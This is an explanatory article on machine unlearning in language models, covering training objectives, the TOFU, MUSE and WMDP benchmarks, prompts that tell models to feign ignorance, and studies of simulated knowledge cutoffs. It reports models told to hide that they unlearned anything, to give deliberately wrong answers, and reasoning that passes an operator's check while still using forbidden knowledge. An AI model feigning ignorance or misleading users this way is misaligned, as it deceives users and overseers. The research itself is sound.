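# Making Language Models Unlearn Knowledge: Feigned Ignorance, Substitute Completions and Examples of Harmful Output

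## What it means for a language model to unlearn something

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove something from a trained AI model, such as a private person's address or the text of a novel. In *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, the Stanford researcher Ken Liu (2024) describes the goal as a model that behaves like one trained on the same data minus the part to be unlearned. There are three reasons for doing this. European privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased, authors and newspapers object to models that reproduce their writing, and developers worry about safety, above all that a model could help someone build a weapon. All of these demands are hard to meet with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because of how they acquire knowledge.

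### How a model comes to hold a fact

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the words "Harry's best friends are Hermione and", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probabilities depend on the model's weights (or parameters), which are usually billions of numbers.

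Pretraining sets the model's weights. The developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. If the right token is "Ron" and the model gives it a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if the probability is 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a much smaller, chosen set of texts, such as questions with good answers. A system prompt, which a chatbot's operator places before the user's words, steers the answers without changing the weights.

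When people asked Google to remove links under the European right to be forgotten, the company could delete them from its index because each link had its own entry. A language model doesn't store facts as separate entries. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a model's knowledge as distributed and entangled: many weights contribute to each fact and the same weights serve many facts, so an edit aimed at one fact can damage others. Removing a fact from the training data is also hard. Ken Liu gives the example of the statement that Biden is the US president, which appeared in news articles, books and casual messages in more wordings than anyone could list. Even a developer willing to pay for a complete retraining would first have to find every reference among trillions of tokens.

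### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained model

Researchers therefore work with examples. The *forget set* is a collection of texts that represents the forget target, which is the fact, topic or behaviour the model should stop showing. The *retain set* contains examples of what the model must still know, and it limits the side effects of unlearning. The ideal comparison is the *retrained model*, which is trained from scratch on the same data without the forget target.

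Exact unlearning means producing the model that would result from retraining without the deleted data, or something statistically identical to it. One scheme, SISA, reduces the computation required by splitting the training data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them. The scheme is poorly suited to large language models because developers train a single model on all the data. Nearly all unlearning work on language models is approximate instead. Researchers start from the finished model and try to move it towards what retraining would have produced, usually without a retrained model to check against.

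The forget set for a language model need not come from its training data, as Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. Someone may write the samples specifically for unlearning, or extract them from the model. The unlearning then has to carry over from those samples to other texts about the same subject.

### Suppression and removal

Suppose a user asks two chatbots who Harry Potter's best friends are, and both reply that they do not know. The first has a system prompt that forbids the subject. Its weights still favour "Ron" in the right context, and a user who asks indirectly or gets around the system prompt may well get the name. The second was trained on data that contained neither the books nor anything about them. No rewording of the question will get the name from it, and teaching it the story would take as much training as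 teaching it any new story.

*Suppression* means that the model no longer shows the knowledge, though it may still be in the weights, as with the chatbot that will not answer. *Removal*, which describes the chatbot that cannot answer, means that nobody can recover the knowledge from the weights with less effort than teaching it anew. Shankar and colleagues describe an intermediate state in which the internal traces are weaker but still present. They found no method that produces a model strictly equivalent to the retrained one. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns that people who treat removal and suppression as interchangeable will misjudge what unlearning can do for legal compliance.

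How much the difference matters depends on the motive for unlearning, and it matters a great deal for safety. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues for unlearning because attackers can get past a model's refusals with specially written prompts, known as jailbreaks, but a jailbroken model can't reveal hazardous knowledge it doesn't have. That argument holds only if unlearning actually removes the knowledge.

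For copyright, Shankar and colleagues consider suppression sufficient in standard conditions, since the typical opponent can only query the model and show that it reproduces a text. Ken Liu thinks unlearning would probably have to be exact and provable to settle a copyright violation, if it can settle one at all. The disagreement seems to depend on whether the violation occurs in the output or already in training on the text, which courts will decide.

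To protect privacy, unlearning must also hide that a record was in the training data. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, give the example of a patient whose record helped to train a diagnostic model. If an outsider can tell that the record was used, they can link the patient to the disease, even if the model never repeats any of the record. After unlearning, the model can still reveal that the record was used by predicting it either unusually well or unusually badly.

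### The training objective

Most methods that change the weights fit one template, which Liu and colleagues write as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_f)\in D_f}\big[\ell(y_f\mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $D_f$ the forget set, $D_r$ the retain set, $x$ a prompt and $\ell$ the loss. The left-hand term, the forget loss, is small when the model answers prompts about the forget target with $y_f$, the response the developer wants after unlearning. The right-hand term, the retain loss, is small when the model still gives the original answers $y$ to everything else. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the retain set counts.

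The developer has to choose $y_f$. It can be a substitute completion, which is a plausible continuation free of the forget target, or a refusal such as "I don't know". It is also possible to do without one. *Gradient ascent* keeps the original answer $y$ from the forget set and reverses the sign of the usual loss, so that training makes the answer less probable:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GA}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

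where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to $y$ after $x$. The idea is that if lowering the loss taught the model the text, raising the loss should undo the lesson.

Gradient ascent has no natural end, because the loss it raises has no upper bound, whereas the loss in ordinary training cannot fall below zero. Lowering the probability of "Ron" from 0.9 to 0.01 raises the loss from 0.1 to 4.6. At one in a million the loss is 13.8, and it can keep rising long after the name has vanished from the output. The push on a token's score is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so in ordinary training it fades as the model gets the token right. In gradient ascent it grows to full strength as the token disappears, and then stays there. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, analysed a simple classifier and concluded that each step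 can move the model by a constant amount, with no limit on the total. In their experiments, the match with the retrained model improved very briefly and then got worse, while general ability dropped quickly to zero and the model produced gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) reported better results earlier, in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. They found that gradient ascent on chosen token sequences made larger models forget them with little or no loss of general ability, and that a few iterations sometimes even improved the model. The findings may be compatible, since a procedure that eventually wrecks a model can still work well if it is stopped early enough, but this makes the stopping point critical.

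Adding the retain loss helps but does not solve the problem. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) tried to make models forget invented authors. Some of their methods combined gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Even with retain data, models began to produce gibberish after as few as two passes through the forget set. One model answered a question about a writer's future plans with half a sentence followed by the word "running" repeated over and over.

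Zhang and colleagues changed the forget loss itself. Their negative preference optimization, or NPO, minimizes

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_{ref}$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta$ a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a factor that starts at one and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes less probable than it was at the outset, so examples that the model has already unlearned gradually stop pulling on the weights. The drift away from the original model continues, only much more slowly.

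### What should the model say instead?

Gradient ascent also doesn't specify what replaces the lost answer. Probabilities must add up to one, so when "Ron" becomes less likely, other tokens become more likely, but the formula doesn't determine which ones. It is also unclear what the replacement should be. Ken Liu asks who a model should think Biden is, if not a politician. A model retrained without the knowledge might decline to answer, guess, or confidently invent something. Training that model is usually too expensive, so the practitioner has to decide which behavior to aim for.

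Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unlearners Can Lie* that the model should admit its ignorance and keep admitting it when the user asks again. One example is Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its cardiovascular risks. The model made up a description of the drug after unlearning by a method that scrambles its internal representation of the forget set, and it repeated meaningless tokens after unlearning by NPO. Someone looking for medical information is better off with "I don't know" than with either response.

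Yet this standard is different from resembling the retrained model. Language models often invent answers to questions about things they never learned, and a faithful imitation of the retrained model would do the same. A refusal can also reveal too much. If a model answers questions about every obscure person except one, the exception suggests that someone asked for a deletion. Liu and colleagues note that refusals may also spread to questions outside the forget target, and that substitute completions blur the line between a legitimate answer and a hallucination.

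### Known examples, vague requests and "just ask"

Ken Liu's survey of May 2024 sorts the field partly by how precisely someone can specify what the model should forget. He sets apart exact unlearning and methods based on differential privacy, which limit by design how much any single training example can affect the model. Both offer guarantees but are hard to apply to large models. The remaining methods are empirical, meaning that people change the model's behaviour and then test whether the change worked.

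Sometimes the *examples to forget are known*. In a 2023 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, contestants received a small image classifier and a complete list of the face photographs it should forget, and had to make it match models retrained without them. Even with a small network and a complete list, the winning entry scored about 0.12 on the organizers' scale, well below the retrained models' score of about 0.19. Plain gradient ascent scored about 0.06.

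More often a request concerns *underspecified knowledge*, a concept or fact that no list of examples can fully cover. Liu asks, for example, whether unlearning Joe Biden includes unlearning the colour of his cat. The training methods stay much the same, but researchers must first find or make the examples. They used GPT-4 to help produce alternative text without the identifying names when unlearning Harry Potter, and collected hate speech to unlearn harmful behaviour. Success on those examples does not show that the model has lost the same knowledge in other forms.

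Liu calls his last category "just ask". The operator uses the system prompt to tell a capable model to pretend that it does not know something, or fills the prompt with false examples for it to follow. The weights do not change, so this can only suppress the knowledge, not remove it. Liu expects asking the model to pretend to work best for common knowledge that it has captured well. He does not dismiss the approach, because fine-tuning comes with no proof of unlearning either.

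### Three benchmarks

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) identifies TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the most used and cited test sets for unlearning in language models.

**TOFU** is about privacy. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned models on all of them. The task is then to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. Because the authors appear nowhere else, fine-tuning a fresh copy on the remaining ones gives a practical stand-in for the retrained model. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 out of 1 for the overlap of its answers with the true ones before it had seen any of the authors, and 0.98 after fine-tuning, so the target for unlearning is not zero. The initial score is presumably that high because a wrong answer shares much of its wording with the true one.

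**MUSE**, by Lee and colleagues, uses BBC news articles from after August 2023 and the Harry Potter novels, so it covers copyright as well as privacy. For the novels, the retain set is a fan encyclopedia about the same stories, which deliberately makes it hard to separate what the model should forget from what it should keep. The benchmark measures verbatim recall, answers to questions and signs that the text was in the training data. It also checks whether the model stays useful and whether unlearning still works with large forget sets and repeated requests.

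**WMDP** tests unlearning done for safety. Li and colleagues collected several thousand multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that are closely related to dangerous knowledge but do not reveal it. Each question has four options, so a model that has lost the knowledge should score about 25 per cent, while its scores on general tests should not drop. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses a common set-up in which specialist papers are the forget set and Wikipedia text is the retain set.

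TOFU and MUSE first fine-tune the knowledge into a model, as Dorna and colleagues note, whereas WMDP uses models as their developers released them. A fact learned in a few recent passes over a small file may be easier to remove than one that appeared thousands of times in pretraining, so a method's success with invented authors is weak evidence that it would work on famous ones.

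## Telling a model to pretend it does not know

A *forget instruction* is text in the prompt that tells a model to act as if it did not know the forget target. It requires no training or access to the weights, so anyone who can write a chatbot's system prompt can try it. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and Smith (2024) tested it on Harry Potter, where it worked fairly well, and on TOFU's invented authors, where it did not work at all. They also used a related prompt on WMDP's hazardous knowledge, which worked but had serious side effects.

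### How the instruction works

Software places the instruction before the user's question, and the model receives both as one sequence of tokens. Thaker and colleagues wrote a two-sentence instruction for Harry Potter. In the first sentence, they tell the model that it is an assistant who is supposed to unlearn the book series and should answer "as if you never knew about it". The second is "Don't tell anyone that you unlearned anything." Without the second sentence, a model could comply by saying it had been told to forget Harry Potter, which a model retrained without the books would never do.

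A model that has only been pretrained would treat these sentences as a passage to continue. Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses, teaches it to treat them as instructions for its answer. In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore regard such prompts as usable only with instruction-tuned models.

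Like any system prompt, the instruction can change the answer but not the weights. The answer $y$ to a question $x$ comes from $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ without the instruction and from $\pi_\theta(y\mid s,x)$ with an instruction $s$, where the weights $\theta$ are the same. If "Ron" has a probability of 0.9 after the question alone and 0.02 with the instruction added, deleting the instruction returns the probability to 0.9. Fine-tuning produces new weights $\theta'$, so the change persists whatever the prompt contains.

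Pretending not to know something also requires the knowledge that the model is supposed to hide. To avoid a question about a phoenix in a headmaster's office, the model has to connect the phoenix with Harry Potter and then answer as though it had not.

*CAP* (2026), which uses plain prompting as one of its baselines, also describes Soft Prompt Unlearning, which trains a few artificial tokens and puts them in front of the input instead of an instruction in words. Like plain prompting, this method leaves the main weights unchanged.

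The wording of the instruction matters. For WMDP, Thaker and colleagues told the model to answer incorrectly, which may have been the practical choice because a multiple-choice test leaves no room for "I don't know". But answering incorrectly is different from not knowing. Someone who knows nothing about a four-option question will still guess it right a quarter of the time, while someone who answers wrongly on purpose has to know the right answer to avoid it.

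### Harry Potter, invented authors and hazardous biology

The Harry Potter test consists of 300 prompts, many of them unfinished sentences about the story, and GPT-4 grades each response from 0 to 5 for familiarity with the books. The instruction halved Llama-2-7B's score, but the model still scored higher, and so worse, than a copy of it that other researchers, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich, had fine-tuned for 20 steps to forget the books. With the instruction, Llama-2-13B did better than that fine-tuned copy, and GPT-4 did better than every Llama-2 model in the comparison, fine-tuned or not.

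Thaker and colleagues attribute the trend to larger models being better at following instructions. They acknowledge that their comparison with fine-tuning is uneven, because the prompted models were large and the fine-tuned one was small. Fine-tuning did better on the one model where both methods were available.

The instruction also affected questions unrelated to Harry Potter. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible of four endings for a short description, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 0.577 to 0.189, which is below the 0.25 expected from guessing. On ARC-easy, a set of school science questions, accuracy fell from 0.744 to 0.639, while two other tests hardly changed. The copy that Eldan and Russinovich had fine-tuned for 120 steps lost at most 0.026 on any of the four. Thaker and colleagues conclude that the model is highly sensitive to how a question is asked.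 An operator who kept the instruction in the system prompt would face this loss of accuracy in every conversation.

On TOFU, a one-line instruction to forget the chosen authors did not change the model's responses. The model, a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, generally repeated the memorized answers word for word. Thaker and colleagues filtered the model's output for this benchmark instead. The failure matters because TOFU represents the typical privacy request, in which an obscure person wants a model to forget them.

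On WMDP, the instruction to answer incorrectly lowered accuracy in biology by 15 points, from 63.7 to 48.7 per cent, but it also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, by 12 points, from 58.1 to 46.1 per cent. RMU, the fine-tuning method that Li and colleagues proposed along with the benchmark, lowered biology accuracy to 31.2 per cent and MMLU accuracy by one point. MMLU's questions on virology and computer security, where a loss is understandable, are too few to explain the 12-point drop. The model evidently gave wrong answers, or became confused, on subjects that nobody wanted it to forget.

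### Refusals, theatrical denials and wrong answers

GPT-4's responses were mostly refusals. Given a sentence about the Hogwarts headmaster and the Ministry, it produced an apology, a statement that it had no information about them and a request for more context. Llama-2-7B's response to a question about the device that let Hermione travel back in time was more theatrical. It denied any knowledge of such a thing, addressed the user as Hermione and included stage directions such as "blinks innocently" and "giggles nervously". Perhaps an instruction to keep a secret led the model to play a character who is obviously hiding something.

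The pretence often failed. When asked to name the potion that gives the drinker another person's appearance, Llama-2-7B replied that it was not sure it had heard of it, then answered "Polyjuice Potion". When given a sentence about Snape teaching students to brew, it denied any knowledge of the subject but mentioned Harry Potter and Hogwarts, neither of which was in the prompt.

GPT-4's failures were subtler. Given a prompt about an owl delivering an invitation to attend a school of something, the model answered "magic and wizardry" before apologizing that it could give no further details. Thaker and colleagues print three refusals and three failures for GPT-4. The prompts for all three refusals contain a giveaway such as "Hogwarts" or "wizarding world", and the prompts for the failures don't. Six examples can't establish a rule, but they fit the idea that a model has to recognize a subject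 before it can feign ignorance of it. The outputs are also hard to grade. One of the failures is a vague continuation about a castle with moving staircases and talking portraits, which someone who had never read the books might have written.

Instructing a model to answer incorrectly produces a third form of pretence. Asked who Harry Potter's best friends are, a model that followed this instruction might name Draco and Neville, in the same tone it would use for a correct answer.

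A refusal is the least harmful of these responses for a user, though it is false if the model claims to have no information. A theatrical denial doesn't answer the question and draws attention to what the model is hiding. A wrong answer gives the user no warning, so a student who asks about a disease could leave with a false belief. Wrong answers also don't reliably stop a determined questioner. If the model always avoids the right option in a multiple-choice question, the questioner can remove each option it picks and ask again until only the right one is left.

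Thaker and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to forget were more likely to invent facts than prompted models, which refused more reliably. They see this as an advantage of prompting, at least where people depend on the answers being true.

### Other models and other wordings

Liu, Wang and colleagues repeated the WMDP test on five models, instructing them not to answer questions in the hazardous subjects correctly. The table gives accuracy in per cent, without and with the instruction.

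| Model | Parameters | Biology, without | Biology, with | MMLU, without | MMLU, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 billion | 64.2 | 63.2 | 58.9 | 57.8 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 34 billion | 76.2 | 43.0 | 72.8 | 61.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 47 billion | 71.6 | 46.4 | 67.7 | 61.9 |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | 141 billion | 77.3 | 56.4 | 73.9 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat | 236 billion | 76.5 | 54.4 | 74.7 | 71.2 |

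The smallest model practically ignored the instruction and the larger ones followed it to some extent, which partly agrees with the Harry Potter results. But Yi-34B had the biggest drop, even though another model was seven times its size. Yi-34B also lost the most on MMLU, so part of its apparent forgetting may be a general decline in accuracy.

A rough calculation shows how far these models were from obeying. If a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is $k + (1-k)/4$. Yi-34B's accuracy of 76.2 per cent therefore implies that it knew about 68 per cent of the answers. If it had missed all of those, it would have scored about 8 per cent. It scored 43.0 per cent, so it withheld roughly half of what it knew. DeepSeek-V2 withheld about a third. The usual target on WMDP, 25 per cent, is misleading for this kind of instruction, because a model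 that reached it would still know many of the answers and give some of them.

Prompting also targeted subjects poorly. Liu, Wang and colleagues told Zephyr-7B to answer questions on economics, law and physics incorrectly but still answer questions on neighbouring subjects correctly. Its accuracy rose from 58.1 to 61.5 per cent in economics and fell from 74.1 to 66.7 per cent in jurisprudence, one of the subjects it was supposed to keep.

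Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, also used TOFU's invented authors, but with a different instruction. They told the model that the question involves sensitive content and that it should avoid providing the knowledge or state that it cannot. This asks the model to withhold what it knows more than to pretend ignorance. For the task of forgetting two authors, they measured how much of the true answer's wording reappeared in the response, on a scale from 0 to 1.

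| Model | No instruction | With instruction | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Falcon3-7B-Instruct | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

So an instruction can have an effect on TOFU, even with Llama-2-7B, where the earlier wording had none. Falcon3 came close to the retrained model, while Llama-3.2 still gave most of the memorized text. The effect was also inconsistent across questions. Asked about the profession of one invented author's father, Llama-2-7B gave the true answer, civil engineer, despite the instruction, while the retrained model answered that he was a teacher.

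TOFU also measures forget quality, which compares how strongly the unlearned model and the retrained model prefer true answers to false ones. The score is a p-value, and a low value means that a statistical test can tell the two models apart. The instruction raised it from 0.007 to 0.097 for Falcon3. For Qwen2.5 it stayed at 0.007, so the test could still tell the model's preferences from those of the retrained model, although its overlap with the true answers had fallen by more than 40 per cent.

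The same pattern appeared when Deng and colleagues tried the instruction on MUSE's news articles, using Llama-2-7B. The score for verbatim copying fell from 58.4 to 15.4, below the retrained model's 20.8, but the score for answering questions about the articles fell only from 63.9 to 47.9, against 33.1 for the retrained model. The measure of whether an outsider could detect the articles in the training data went from −99.8 to −99.6, where zero would match the retrained model. The instruction would therefore help a publisher worried about copying, but do practically nothing for a person who wants to hide that their data was ever used.

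These figures don't include side effects. Performance on everything the models were meant to keep was identical to the last decimal with and without the instruction, so Deng and colleagues probably added the instruction only to questions about the forget target. In practice, someone or something would have to identify those questions. The models are also small by the standards of 2026. Current frontier models follow instructions much better, and if the trend in the Harry Potter test holds, they should also be better at pretending not to know.

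### Does it count as unlearning?

The obvious objection is that the model has forgotten nothing. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) divides a language model into a step that prepares the input, a transformer that holds the weights, and a rule for choosing tokens from the probabilities. A forget instruction changes only the input step and leaves the transformer as it was, so the information is "not truly removed".

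Other definitions refer only to behaviour. *LACUNA* (2026) lists four criteria: the output on forget prompts should differ substantially from the unwanted response, the effect should extend to paraphrases, answers to other prompts should stay similar, and the procedure should require less computation than retraining. A perfect forget instruction would satisfy all four. The instructions tested so far fall short on the first three, but a more capable model might follow them well enough to succeed.

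Thaker and colleagues accept that prompting does not meet formal definitions of unlearning that concern the weights. But they argue that the right standard depends on the *threat model*, an explicit statement of who might try to get the information and how. In their threat model, users can only send prompts and receive text through an API. These users are "honest but curious", meaning they ask ordinary questions about the forget target but don't craft jailbreaks or adapt their questions to earlier answers. They cannot distinguish between two models that give the same outputs, even if the weights differ.

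They add that privacy unlearning makes little sense in any other setting. If a developer has already published the weights, people can keep the old copy, so later changes to the model won't take the data back. If the weights have stayed private, outsiders see only the outputs. Their second reply is that the evidence does not justify treating fine-tuning as genuine unlearning. Other researchers had already extracted Harry Potter material from Eldan and Russinovich's fine-tuned model, and nobody had conclusively shown that fine-tuned models resist recovery better than prompted ones.

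The second reply is a fair criticism of fine-tuning, but it doesn't make the two methods equivalent. A prompted model certainly retains the knowledge, while a fine-tuned model has to be tested to find out whether it does. Thaker and colleagues concede that purely prompt-based methods may be easier to jailbreak for this reason.

The threat-model argument is stronger for privacy than for safety. It assumes an honest but curious user, whereas Li and colleagues had a jailbreaking attacker in mind. A developer might also unlearn dangerous biology before first publishing a model's weights. Unlearning would then be useful because no old copy is in circulation, but a forget instruction would be worthless because whoever downloads the weights also writes the prompt.

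Even a standard based only on outputs can rule out the most successful pretence. Liu, Wang and colleagues judge a method by how closely its outputs match those of the retrained model, which they think is very unlikely to answer with a stock refusal. GPT-4's polite apologies were the best result in the Harry Potter test, but they would fail this standard.

Thaker and colleagues recommend prompting as a stopgap while a developer prepares a more thorough method, and as an easy way to generate example answers for fine-tuning. They also conclude that, because most studies of unlearning in language models examine only the outputs, a method that leaves every weight unchanged can score as well on the benchmarks as one that changes them. Researchers who believe that fine-tuning does more than prompting will need tests that examine the weights.

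## How well models act as if they did not know

Someone who did not know a fact would not know what follows from it either, so a model that pretends convincingly must hide both. Researchers have tested this by telling models that their memory ends on an earlier date, and by having them play people who know less than the models do.

Suppose an instruction tells a model that its memory ends on 31 December 2019, and a user asks about the outlook for office rents in 2020. The forget target is everything that happened later, including the pandemic that emptied offices that spring. The model would fail most crudely by mentioning the virus. An analyst writing in December 2019 would probably have extended the recent trend, but the model could predict falling rents and give reasons available at the time, such as slower growth or a drift towards working from home. No sentence in that answer would break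 the instruction, yet the forecast would rest on knowledge the model is supposed to lack.

A single answer can't reveal this kind of leak, because the analyst might also have predicted a fall, for poor reasons or by luck. Researchers can instead ask questions to which an ignorant person would give a definite but now outdated answer. They can also collect hundreds of forecasts and check whether the model is more accurate than an ignorant forecaster could be.

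### Questions that depend on an unmentioned event

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses three kinds of questions that a model should answer as if its knowledge ended at an earlier cutoff date. The 675 *factual* questions ask directly about something that changed, such as who is president of the United States, with a cutoff of 2022. The 303 *semantic* questions ask for the meaning of a word. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock. The 689 *counterfactual* questions depend on an event that the question doesn't mention. With a cutoff of 2018, the model should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, as planned, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 came after the cutoff. With a cutoff before the Brexit referendum, it should answer that EU citizens will be free to work in Britain in 2021.

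The first of the two prompts tested tells the model to use only what was publicly available before a given year, and to assume it never learned anything that came later, even if it seems "obvious or intuitive". The second lets the model think step by step internally but forbids it to reason about any later event or trend. Both require an answer without explanation.

Averaged over GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, the prompts succeeded on 82.5 per cent of the factual questions, 70.0 per cent of the semantic ones and 19.2 per cent of the counterfactual ones. The semantic figure overstates success, because a definition passes if the instruction moves it even slightly closer to the old meaning, and a random change of wording would do that about half the time. The counterfactual result matters most, because it shows that the models could usually avoid stating a forbidden fact when asked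 for it, but still used it to answer a different question about four times in five.

Gao and colleagues then compared two of these models with reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The table gives the success rates for the first prompt, in per cent.

| Model | Reasoning model | Factual | Semantic | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 81.6 | 57.8 | 15.2 |
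| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 84.1 | 66.7 | 72.3 |
| GPT-4o | no | 85.5 | 74.6 | 14.4 |
| OpenAI o3 | yes | 89.9 | 56.8 | 47.8 |

Reasoning made little difference on the factual questions but a very large difference on the counterfactual ones. To answer "2020" for the Olympics, a model has to identify that the postponement came after its supposed cutoff and then infer what people expected before the postponement, and it has no opportunity to take either step if it answers immediately.

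### Recalling the cutoff before answering

That result suggests asking an ordinary model to reason aloud. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* and found that it often made models do worse. They kept the first of the two earlier prompts and changed only what the model writes before its answer. With *Self-Recall*, it writes one short sentence stating its own cutoff. With *Question-Recall*, it writes one sentence about events relevant to the question, with their years. The table shows the percentage of counterfactual questions for which each model picked the right outdated answer from four options.

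| Model | Direct answer | "Step by step" | Self-Recall | Self-Recall, then Question-Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.0 | 32.6 | 53.2 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o | 50.5 | 25.1 | 64.6 | 66.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6 | 61.2 | 68.4 | 70.2 |

These percentages aren't comparable with the 19.2 per cent in the earlier study because Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models could answer without a cutoff, and they scored the answers differently. In their own test, adding the two sentences raised scores by 9 to 20 points. The gains on factual questions were less consistent. The combination raised Llama's score from 68.1 to 80.3 per cent but lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 80.7 to 78.8.

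One of their examples suggests that thinking aloud backfired because the model wrote down the fact it was supposed not to know, which then influenced its answer. The question is when YouTube launched its Partner Program, the cutoff is 2005, and one option is "Never launched". Asked to think step by step, the model wrote that YouTube began in 2005 and introduced the programme in 2007, then answered 2007. With Self-Recall, it wrote that its knowledge stopped at the end of 2004 and chose "Never launched".

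A model can answer correctly without pretending well. When the question was whether El Salvador had adopted Bitcoin as legal tender, with a cutoff of 2021, the step-by-step response gave the exact date in June 2021 on which the country's parliament passed the law. The response then claimed to have no information about events after 2020 and answered no, which the test counts as a success.

Asai and colleagues also built a set of 900 wars, battles and other events since the thirteenth century, and asked Llama-3.3-70B whether each had ever occurred. They set the cutoff anywhere from the year of the event to nine years before it. On average, the model answered correctly 72.0 per cent of the time with the direct prompt and 89.5 per cent with both recall sentences combined. With the direct prompt, its accuracy rose from 67.3 per cent when the cutoff was the year of the event to 74.9 per cent when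 it was nine years earlier. But the right answer was always "no", so a model that denied everything would have had a perfect score. A fairer test would include events from before the cutoff, which the model should still acknowledge.

### Forecasts that are too good

The question about office rents has no single right answer for someone in 2019, only better and worse estimates. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore compared pretended ignorance with real ignorance in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. The answers to 201 questions became known before any model's training data ended, and the answers to the other 276 became known after every model's training data had ended. They told every model that its knowledge stopped on 1 January 2023, before any of the answers were known. If the pretence worked,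 the models would forecast both groups equally well.

Accuracy was measured with the Brier score, $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25. Suppose the question was whether rents in a city would fall in 2020, and they did. A forecaster who gave a fall a 20 per cent chance scores 0.64. A model that gives it 70 per cent, while citing only reasons available in 2019, scores 0.09. One such score could be luck, but a consistently lower average on the older questions suggests that the model is using its knowledge of what happened.

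Without an instruction, the models did much better on the older questions. The cutoff instruction removed 48 per cent of that advantage overall, 91 per cent for business questions but only 33 per cent for politics and geopolitics. Li, Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller reduction for politics and geopolitics to the heavy coverage of events such as elections. This counts against Ken Liu's expectation that pretending works best for common knowledge, at least when the knowledge can influence an answer without appearing in it.

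The later questions might have been harder. To check this, the researchers compared the models on questions about the last quarter of 2024, a period covered by DeepSeek-V3.2's training data but not by GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better, with an average score of 0.136 against GPT-5.1's 0.204 (lower is better). DeepSeek was slightly worse on questions whose answers neither model could know, so its advantage here probably came from what it had already read.

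When the researchers asked the models to write out their reasoning as well as observe the cutoff, more than 98 per cent of the texts contained no reference to anything after the date, but the models kept their advantage on the older questions. An operator who checked the reasoning only for forbidden statements would have passed nearly all of the texts and missed the leak.

Finance researchers have run into the same problem, because a model that remembers how share prices moved can seem good at predicting them. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) cites earlier studies that found such hindsight even with prompts written to prevent it. The expensive alternative is to train a model without the later text. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of models trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens each, with no text from after a given date. In one check, the prediction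 errors of a model with a 2020 cutoff rose steadily on text written after that year. When the researchers used a version trained on later text to trade on past news, its Sharpe ratio, which is return relative to risk, rose from 3.20 to 3.65. That increase measures the advantage of hindsight, which a forget instruction would have to eliminate.

### Characters who overhear too much

Role-play tests the same skill with information in the prompt instead of the weights. A video game may give a model a description of the whole scene and ask it to speak as one character, who has seen and heard only part of it. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) uses scenes in which people near the character mention where an object is hidden, either out of earshot or in a language the character doesn't speak. A companion then asks the character what they said.

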